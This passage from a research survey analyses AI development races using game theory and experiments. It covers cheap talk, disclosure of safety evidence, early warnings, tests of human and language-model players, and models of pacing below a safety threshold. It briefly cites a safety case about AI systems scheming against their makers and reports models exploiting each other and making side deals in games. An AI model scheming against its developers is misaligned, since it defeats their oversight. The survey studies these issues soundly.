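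Without communication, a race was certain. With it, both developers hold back in about 68 percent of pairings. In another 12 percent, one developer races while the other trusts it and holds back, and in the rest both race. If only 0.01 percent of developers were determined to race, both would hold back 96 percent of the time. The equilibrium in the table would not exist if more than 3.7 percent were determined to race.

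That requirement is demanding, and there are others. The true game must almost always be a stag hunt. Each developer must know how costs are distributed, and one developer's cost must be independent of the other's, which is doubtful for companies that share investors and hire from one another. They must also arrive at an equilibrium in which two companies that both announce a race then hold back. It's hard to imagine real laboratories interpreting each other's statements that way. The result shows that talk can overcome this kind of fear, but I would not use it to predict how talk will affect real developers.

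This kind of talk also can't protect everyone who trusts it. Determined racers would never reveal themselves, so in any equilibrium that sometimes avoids a race, they must sometimes exploit peaceful rivals. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval accord that limited Germany's fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. The British found Hitler's true strength hard to assess and decided to trust him anyway. A player can distinguish itself from such liars by doing something that would be too damaging for them to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this for a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and wants to reassure a rival that it won't abuse that advantage. For example, the state can make a sacrifice up front or arrange to be worse off if it breaks its word.

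### Claims that others can check

Evidence that a developer can hide but cannot fake works differently from talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of such verifiable disclosure to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The theory's central result is that staying silent can reveal what the speaker is hiding.

Suppose each member of an alliance can publish an audited safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and wants its partners to think it is as safe as possible. If nobody published, partners would assume an average score of 50, so every member with a higher score would publish. Partners would then assume that silent members scored between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so members above 25 would publish too. The same reasoning repeats until every member with a score above zero has a reason to publish. Partners can therefore assume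 that a silent member scored zero, and no rule is needed to force disclosure.

This reasoning fails if a silent member might have nothing to report. If there is an even chance that a member never ran the test, partners give a silent member some benefit of the doubt, and members that did run it stay silent if they scored below about 41. Members also withhold low scores if publishing any result would itself harm them. If that harm equaled a loss of 10 points of reputation, members with scores below 20 would stay silent even when everyone knew they had been tested.

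A third difficulty is that a disclosure may reach more than one audience. Ding models a laboratory that may find verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can respond, for instance by patching software. But a competitor also sees the warning, and because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, it may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most when competitors speed up, so they have the most reason to stay silent.

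In Ding's main numerical example, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones. The competitor speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. It does not take silence as a sign of danger, because only one project in five has such evidence. Warnings still reduce the chance of an accident in this example, but by only 0.024 percentage points. Larger rewards for reporting lead to more warnings but also more racing, and if the reward is large enough, warnings make an accident more likely.

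When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings, the competitor speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold, even though the confidential reports reach fewer defenders. Both results depend on the chosen numbers. There is little direct evidence on how real developers respond, and Ding notes that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But news of progress can provoke a response. OpenAI has reported starting targeted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

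### Early warnings that nobody acts on

When a developer shares evidence of danger, its rival must still believe the evidence and be willing to act on it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines both problems. In the model, two competing laboratories each have a private early warning system that can detect a serious risk before it arrives. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence.

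The first result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. (Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its present state after the conditions that produced it have changed.) Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it sets its risk threshold for acting too high for the warning to be useful. Suppose both would benefit from a joint safety project once the probability of catastrophe passed 10 percent, but neither would start one alone below 40 percent. A warning of 25 percent then leaves both waiting, even if both believe it. More accurate tests would not solve this problem, but agreeing beforehand on the level at which both must act might, if each could rely on the other to keep the agreement.

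The second result concerns selective disclosure, in which a laboratory shows only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe. This can undermine trust in shared evidence generally. For example, if a harmless model fails any one test 10 percent of the time, a laboratory that runs 20 tests has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. It can publish complete, accurate records of that failure, but a rival that doesn't know how many tests the laboratory ran should give the failure little weight.

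According to the model, a warning is most credible to rivals that are nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. Laboratories with similar abilities are often close competitors, so those most likely to believe a warning often have the most to lose by acting on it. An independent evaluator working inside the laboratory that issues the warning might confirm the evidence without being a competitor. The paper also assesses whether current warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that a laboratory cannot gain by manipulating them. It offers a simplified way to score early warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI systems that scheme against their makers.

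Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces all sides that the danger is real. In its winner-takes-all model, this does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first. If each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning increases that pressure, because each has a stronger reason to deploy before a rival it considers more careless. A warning shot substantially reduces the pressure only if it is bad enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

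### Knowing who is ahead

Developers also have private information about their progress, but sharing it is less clearly beneficial. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, disaster generally becomes more likely as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on assuming that the team with the best score always wins.

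They keep the rest of the set-up, with two states that each trade safety for performance, but add luck. How much luck matters depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. When m is zero, each side has an even chance whatever it does. As m grows, a small lead in performance becomes more likely to bring victory, and when m is infinite the model is the same as the earlier one. If two equally capable sides compete and only one drops all its precautions, that side wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where e is about 2.718. That is 73 percent when m is 1 and 99.8 percent when m is 6.

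Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. Sides that find they are far apart compete less, since the leader is fairly secure and the laggard has little hope of catching up. Sides that find they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the added danger can outweigh the added safety only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, where enmity is strong (0.9), public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6.

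In the model, luck protects evenly matched rivals that know they are evenly matched. Each chooses a safety level of 2 divided by the product of m and enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 0.9, both take full precautions until m reaches about 2.2, the point at which a side that dropped all its precautions while its rival kept them would win nine times in ten. Their safety level falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. A race in which no side knows any side's capability, including its own, is always at least as safe as one in which each side knows only its own, because nobody can tell whether cutting corners would be worthwhile.

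Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Americans could not check this, and their air force also believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Also in 1957, the Soviet Union publicly proved its abilities by launching Sputnik, the first satellite, and this too led the Americans to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why secrecy sped up one race and disclosure the other by classing the missile race as one with a large gap and the space race as one with a small gap. This fits the model, but a few hand-picked cases cannot test it, especially when the gap is so hard to judge.

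The base model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. When the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, each side gets less of the benefit of its own care, and total risk rises. This version seems closer to AI development, where several companies train and deploy powerful systems at once.

In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude that making capabilities public helps, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, though they warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own. In the paper, they suggest that rivals probably see a race as more decisive when they expect rapid progress. If so, learning that they are level is more dangerous for developers that expect the next few months of research to settle the race. They could still share evidence about dangers while keeping their progress private, but, as in the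 warning model, that evidence can reveal their progress.

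## Experiments on communication and racing

When a liar would make the same promise of restraint as an honest player, whether the promise is worth believing depends on what each side expects. Theory alone can't determine what people will expect in a game, but experiments can show what they do. Experimenters pay volunteers according to how well they play, let some of them exchange messages before playing, and compare the results.

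### Stag hunts with and without messages

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues had pairs of players choose between two options that correspond to hunting a stag and hunting rabbits. If both players hunted the stag, each got 1,000 points. A rabbit hunter got 800 whatever the other player did, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, there were no pairs in which both players hunted the stag when messages were not allowed. The share was 53 percent when one player could announce an intention and 90 percent when both could. In games with an additional, cooperative option, one-way messages still helped, but two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

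Aumann's argument does not apply to this stag hunt because a rabbit hunter gains nothing by lying, whereas competing developers have a motive to lie.

Clark and colleagues tested the argument by changing two payoffs. A player hunting rabbits now earned 700 points if the other player did the same and 900 if the other hunted the stag, which gave rabbit hunters a reason to lie. The 160 participants, at the University of Manchester, each played ten rounds by computer, with a new opponent every time. In the sessions with messages, both players announced an intention before choosing. When both announced the stag, they hunted it together in 137 of 148 cases with the original payoffs, but in only 32 of 130 with the changed ones. In the changed game, the share of pairs in which one player hunted the stag and the other hunted rabbits also rose because of the messages, from 27 to 47 percent.

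Charness got a very different result in Barcelona, with 252 participants and payoffs that gave them the same motive to lie. In each of ten rounds, one member of each pair sent an anonymous partner a slip of paper marked with an intended move. In 95 percent of the messages, senders said they would hunt the stag, and about 94 percent of both senders and receivers then hunted it.

He also tested Farrell's suggestion that the order of decisions matters. Senders chose their move before writing the message, and all the players knew this. Senders still usually announced the stag, but only 57 percent of those who did had chosen it. Of the six groups of players, two settled almost entirely on the stag, two almost entirely on rabbits, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

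| Experiment | Motive to lie? | Who sends a message | Both hunt stag, no messages | Both hunt stag, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | No | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness | Yes | One player, before choosing | 16% | 86% |
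| Charness | Yes | One player, after choosing | 13% | 38% |

The payoffs do not explain why the Manchester and Barcelona results differ. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs with his own procedure, 84 percent of pairs reached the stag outcome. The two experiments also differed in whether one or both players sent messages, whether they used paper or a computer, and which students took part. Charness could not tell which of these differences mattered. Two-way messages worked better than one-way messages in the stag hunt of Cooper and colleagues, so they are not harmful in general. Knowing real developers' payoffs would therefore not be enough to predict whether they would believe one another.

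In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling offer a reason why messages help even when a liar would send them too. They assume that people reason only a few steps ahead and slightly prefer to tell the truth. In Aumann's stag hunt, a player who reasons one step ahead thinks the other chooses at random. This player expects an average payoff of 4.5 from hunting the stag and 7.5 from hunting rabbits, and so hunts rabbits. If this player receives a message, however, they believe it and respond accordingly. A sender who reasons two steps ahead expects that response, so they announce the stag and hunt it. In the model, communication leads both players to hunt the stag whenever both reason at least two steps ahead. The message helps because it reassures a listener who doubts that the other player has thought the game through.

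Players who communicate honestly can also settle on the worse equilibrium. In a third game, Clark and colleagues gave players a positive reason to be truthful, but set the payoff at 900 when both hunted rabbits and 1,000 when both hunted the stag. Pairs kept 18 of their 25 agreements to hunt the stag and 21 of their 22 agreements to hunt rabbits. Overall, players settled on hunting rabbits, apparently because an extra 100 points was not worth the risk of getting nothing. Developers that saw little to gain from joint restraint might likewise use an honest conversation to confirm that they would all keep racing.

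Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) note in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* that players in earlier experiments regularly coordinated well when messages were free and compulsory. But AI companies can stay silent, and their rivals then have to decide what the silence means.

### Promises in a prisoner's dilemma

A written promise did very little to produce cooperation when breaking it earned more money. Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips of paper, in which joint cooperation earned 90 pesetas each and betraying a cooperator earned 120, a difference of about 20 US cents. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 cases and kept their word in only 7 of those. Receivers cooperated after only 6 of the 71 promises. Both players cooperated in 2 percent of pairs.

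Richer conversation has worked much better. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* pooled experiments from 1958 to 1992 on games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two or more players gains by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates. Discussion raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in games played once, and by about 40 points in repeated games where players could talk before every round.

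Daniel Balliet's 2010 review, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, put the average effect of communication on cooperation at about one standard deviation, which is large for a psychological experiment. Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for written messages. A meeting between chief executives resembles face-to-face discussion, while an exchange of published pledges resembles written messages. The effect was stronger in larger groups, which is encouraging for a race with more than two developers.

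Talk can work in these games because many players care about more than money. People who have agreed on a plan face to face may feel bound by it. A developer's managers may feel the same way, though they also answer to people who took no part in the talks.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner compared the effects of communication and punishment in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Players in groups of eight repeatedly chose how many tokens to invest in a shared resource, which paid everyone less when the group overused it. In some versions, players could pay a fee to fine another member. The table shows the groups' earnings from the resource as a percentage of the maximum possible, in the version where each player had more tokens.

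| Version | Before fees and fines | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| Repeated talk, no fines | 73% | 73% |
| Fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| One discussion, group chose not to have fines | 56% | 56% |

Groups that could fine members but not talk did worse than groups without fines, because the fees and fines cost more than the groups gained by using the resource better. Groups that discussed the problem and adopted their own system of fines earned close to the maximum and seldom had to fine anyone. Because these groups chose to adopt fines, some of their success may reflect members who were more cooperative to begin with. Even so, talk seems to let a group not only exchange promises but also agree on what counts as overuse, so that the fines fall on those who overuse the resource.

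### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Some disasters happen only beyond a threshold, and whether players know where that threshold is can determine what kind of game they are playing. The economist Scott Barrett developed this theory for climate treaties, but it can be restated for AI developers.

Suppose there are ten developers, and each can give up as many as 20 units of progress, losing 1 point per unit. Unless they give up at least 150 units together, a catastrophe takes 50 points from each of them. If nine developers each give up an equal share of 15 units, the tenth would save 15 points by racing but lose 50, so it gives up 15 units too. All ten racing is also an equilibrium, because no developer can reach 150 units alone. The threat of catastrophe has turned a dilemma into a coordination game, in which a pledge can help.

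Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Giving up one more unit then lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. That reduction is worth at most 0.5 to the developer, which loses 1 by giving up the unit, so racing is the dominant strategy. But the reduction is worth up to 5 to all ten developers together, so they are again in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the catastrophe is just as bad and the average threshold is the same.

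Whether joint restraint is an equilibrium depends on how wide the range of possible thresholds is. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, each unit a developer gives up within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, which is worth 2.5 to that developer. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium again. It stops being one when the range is wider than 50 units.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the theory in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Players in groups of ten proposed a target for the group, made non-binding pledges of individual contributions, and then contributed. When they knew that the group had to contribute 150 units, most groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, nearly all failed. Players in those groups tended to pledge less than their proposals implied and to contribute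 less than they had pledged. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed sharply as it narrowed, which the theory predicts.

AI looks much more like the case where the threshold is uncertain. Nobody knows at what level of capability, if any, developers would lose control of a system, and the developers disagree about how likely this is. The danger may also rise gradually with speed, leaving no threshold to coordinate on. Better tests could narrow the range of possible thresholds, for example by showing that a particular ability reliably comes before loss of control.

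Developers could instead agree on a limit of their own, such as a cap on computing power. They would then share a definition of restraint, but they would have less incentive to stay under the cap than under a known threshold, because slightly exceeding an arbitrary cap does not cause a catastrophe. Something else would have to deter them from exceeding it.

### An experiment framed as an AI race

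In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play rival technology companies in pairs, and 340 completed the experiment. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit of money if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

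The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players saw their rival's past choices, progress, earnings and risk, but could not send messages. The experiment therefore shows how people race without communication, but does not directly test the effect of communication.

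From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent would make people more careful, but it made no detectable difference. A player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

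The payoffs help explain why the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each gets 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and has only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, so the expected payoff rises to about 99 units. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

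The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the simpler statistical model, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players who began with an Unsafe choice were also more likely to choose Unsafe again later.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly a third higher for each step further behind they were, but this estimate was only just statistically significant. The pattern also did not hold after a player had chosen Unsafe, when players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. This is hard to interpret because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to race anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han found both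 patterns in exploratory analyses, and they caution that these associations do not prove that one move caused the next.

A setback in this game harmed only the player who took the risk. The usual worry about AI is that one developer's carelessness endangers everyone, which gives each developer less reason to be careful than these players had. But a shared danger would also have given the players a reason to want each other to be careful, and perhaps to ask for it.

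### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) put seven language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into the same race and compared them with the human players. Its co-authors include both designers of the original experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's 54 percent was close to the human average, but its choices depended little on its rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of human choices. When the researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the human players but only a few in most models.

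A model's choices are also weak evidence of a settled attitude to risk. Describing the company's executive in the instructions as more or less willing to take risks changed the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may not follow the game at all. Pham and colleagues tested a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison.

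These players could not talk to each other either, so evidence on communication between models must come from other games. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different models play a stag hunt. Each got 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Otherwise the stag hunters got nothing and the hare hunters got 3 points each. Without messages, the models never hunted the stag. When each could first broadcast a single word, they hunted it 96.7 percent of the time. The test favoured communication, because a hare hunter gained nothing by misleading the others and the instructions told the models to send a message that would help them coordinate.

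Communication had mixed effects when the models had a reason to exploit one another. In a second game, Madmoun and Lahlou had four models contribute tokens to a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. The models could then pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the maximum, but average earnings fell by about 31 percent because models that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot was multiplied by 4, contributions with messages reached 100 percent, but at that rate a model loses nothing by contributing because it gets back the full value of each token it gives.

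Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a game closer to an arms race. Two models chose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing, with outcomes ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and any attack ended the game. In 80 games of each version, 65 percent ended in an attack when the models could not exchange messages, and 42.5 percent when they could. The share rose to 81 percent with a third player, and to 100 percent when two players were told exactly how many rounds there would be.

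What the models told each other probably explains little of the drop in attacks, because almost all the attacks in both versions came in the first round, before the models could read one another's messages. Knowing that they would be able to talk may have made them more patient, or the changed instructions may have suggested cooperation.

Cooperation may also depend on who can hear a message. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of models cooperated 59 percent of the time without communication, 92 percent with public messages, and 70 percent with only private ones. One model, Gemini, cooperated less with private messages (31.5 percent) than with none (55.5 percent). Private channels let models make side deals, while public messages created norms that they then followed. These results fit the theoretical case for a pledge that all developers hear together,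 although the experiment tested models following prompts, not companies.

### From the laboratory to companies

The experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. Even when players had a motive to lie, messages led more pairs to hunt stag together in Manchester and Barcelona, but the increase was 13 percentage points in one city and 70 in the other. Several features of the experiments also have no counterpart among developers.

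The stakes in these experiments are tiny. In the Barcelona stag hunt, a player who expected the other to hunt the stag gained only 10 pesetas, about 7 US cents, by hunting it too. With so little at stake, a slight dislike of lying can decide a player's choice. A developer that breaks a promise may gain or lose billions of dollars, so that dislike would have to be far stronger to matter. But the losses from a catastrophe would also be larger, and no laboratory experiment can reproduce the fear of losing everything.

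Experimenters often pair strangers anonymously and change the pairs every round so that reputation and revenge cannot affect the results. Frontier developers know who their rivals are and expect to face them again, which should make promises more credible than they were in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and Chicken, found that players in all three games took account of both a partner's messages and, when they could see it, the partner's previous move. Rival companies can also look at past conduct, but they see less of it, because a company may be able to hide a training run for months, whereas a player in the laboratory learns within minutes what the other did.

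The players in the experiments are also individuals who decide for themselves whether to keep their promises. A chief executive who makes a promise may later face a board or investors who want to break it, or be replaced by someone who never made it. Staff who believed the promise may resist breaking it. Face-to-face discussion worked best in the experiments, but it is also the kind of communication that a company's lawyers are most likely to interrupt.

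## Restraint held in place by the threat of renewed racing

AI developers face the same rivals in each generation of models, so a developer that breaks a promise can expect its rival to retaliate by racing too. This threat can keep developers to a pact even if no court would enforce it.

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma with disaster risks of 0.2 and 0.4 once for each generation of models, with no known last round. If a disaster happens, they lose only that generation's prize. A payoff in the next generation is worth δ times as much to them as the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if the developers are impatient or think the contest may end soon. Both developers hold back until one of them races, and then race in every later generation, a strategy called a grim trigger.

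A developer that keeps the pact gets 5 in every generation. One that breaks it gets 7.2 immediately and 3 in every generation after that, so it gains 2.2 now and loses 2 in each later generation. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ), which outweighs the immediate gain if δ is above 0.52. If a disaster would put both developers out of business for good, δ needs to be only about 0.41, because racing now also endangers every later prize.

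Repetition makes the dilemma resemble a stag hunt. If δ is high enough, joint restraint and racing in every generation are both equilibria, and both developers prefer restraint. A promise that would have no effect in a single round can then help them settle on restraint.

The threat of renewed racing can't sustain restraint if developers know which round is last. Both race in that round because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Chupilkin's language models behaved this way when they knew the number of rounds.

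A decisive win has a similar effect, because a developer that has already won has no retaliation to fear. Suppose δ is 0.9, and a developer that breaks the pact has some chance of winning so completely that it collects the whole prize of 10 in every later generation. If it does not, both developers race from then on. Breaking the pact is worthwhile once that chance exceeds 25 percent, and greater patience raises this threshold to 29 percent at most. Companies that expect the first fully automated AI researcher to settle the race may therefore see little reason to fear retaliation.

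### A race against a rising safety threshold

Real companies can change speed at any time, and a lead in one generation of models carries over to the next. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race with both features. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

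A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. It can then happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, stays level or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because existing models remain dangerous until safety work catches up.

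Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Each additional unit of its own capability multiplies its profits by e^α, and each additional unit of its rival's capability divides them by e^β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate r.

If both firms pace, they advance at speed g along the threshold and face no danger. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β), so pacing forever is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)) for each unit of current profit. If both race from the threshold and the hazard is a constant λ, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but the hazard adds λ to the discount rate. Racing forever is worth R = 1/(r − α + β + λ) for each unit of current profit.

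When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it by the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, rising hazard. It equals 1/R − (r − α + β).

For example, let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40, and racing is worth 1/(3 − 2 + 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. If both firms race, the chance of disaster within one time unit is 59 percent.

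### Three levels of danger

The effective hazard determines which behaviour can last when each firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the threshold now stand:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the point at which R equals P. Racing instead of pacing raises the growth of both firms' profits by (1 − g)(α − β), and if the hazard is smaller than this increase, both firms would rather race. Each firm can guarantee itself at least R by racing from the threshold. It is then always in front or level, so the danger is the same as if both raced, and its rival's capability can never exceed its own. Permanent pacing therefore cannot last if it is worth less than R. Threatening to punish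 racing with a race does not help, because both firms would prefer that race.

A hazard that is "low" in this sense can still be terrible for everyone else. At a hazard of 0.4, two racing firms have a 33 percent chance of disaster within one time unit and an 86 percent chance within five. They race anyway, because racing is worth 0.417 to them and pacing only 0.40. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the harm to society.

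The upper cutoff concerns a firm whose rival always races. If the firm is slightly ahead and slows to the threshold speed, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α, but it avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. When the hazard is larger than the lost growth, the firm is better off slowing down for a while, even alone, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, the value of slowing down depends on how the rival responds. Suppose one firm is on the threshold and 0.1 units ahead. If it paces while its rival races, the rival draws level after 0.2 time units. If the rival then paces too, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader, compared with 0.345 for racing immediately. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to join in, slowing down is worth only 0.340. The leader therefore needs some reason to believe that its rival will stop racing at the threshold,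 and a promise might provide one.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 to 0.2 and from 1 to 0.4. A higher hazard also makes pacing easier to sustain. So does greater patience if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the larger dangers later in a race.

It also matters how early the firms make the pact. Firms already above the threshold have to pause and live with the danger until safety work catches up. In the example, two level firms would rather keep racing once they are more than about 0.06 units above the threshold, where the pause would last only 0.12 time units. Two firms that would have kept an earlier pact may therefore soon prefer racing to making one.

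### The threat to race forever

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to the whole history of the race, which makes a grim trigger possible. Under this strategy, both firms pace along the threshold until one deviates, and then both race forever. Each firm sees the other's speed at once, so a firm that deviates gets no head start. It ends up in a race between equals, which lowers its payoff from 0.40 to 0.345.

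The threat must also be credible, since a firm that carries it out gives up its own safety. It is credible if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best reply to a racing rival from any position. Under that condition, the firms can keep pacing forever if and only if both prefer it to joint racing at every point. This holds for a wide range of profit functions, provided that extra capability always raises a firm's own profits by at least a minimum proportion and never raises its rival's.

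Firms that can cooperate may not choose the safest way to do it. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is constant in the middle range and α is greater than r + λ, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development above the threshold and both get higher payoffs than they would from pacing. The condition fails in the example, where α is 2 and r + λ is 3.9, but the result still shows that a pact that suits the developers may not suit the public.

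### How long a breach can stay hidden

Fudenberg and Koh represent secret training runs by assuming that a new model stays hidden for a fixed time L, the detection lag between a breach and its discovery. The firm then deploys the model, which starts to affect profits and danger.

When a firm secretly starts to race, its rival notices only after a time L, when the first faster model appears. The rival starts racing at once, but its own faster models take another L to appear. So for a time L, the cheat's deployed capability grows at speed 1 while its rival's grows at speed g. This gives the cheat a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps for the rest of the race.

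The value of cheating, B(L), has one part for this head start and one for the race that follows. (It leaves out the first L time units, when profits are the same either way.) With the example's numbers, the cheat's profits, after discounting and allowing for the chance of disaster, shrink at the rate 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4 during the head start. The 0.5 is the damage from a rival that advances at half speed. Once the rival races too, the damage doubles and the rate becomes 2.9. Adding up the profits in both periods gives

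B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

Pacing continues as long as B(L) is at most 0.40. Setting B(L) equal to 0.40 gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L is about 0.61 time units.

| Detection lag | Lead gained | Value of cheating | Does pacing (worth 0.400) survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | Just |
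| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 | No |

The limit of 0.61 time units is a little over seven months if a racing company needs a year to gain a unit of capability, and about eight weeks if it needs three months. A unit is a lot of progress, enough to multiply a firm's profits by 7.4 if its rival stands still. Because the lag is measured in units of progress, a pact could tolerate fewer months of lag if AI development sped up.

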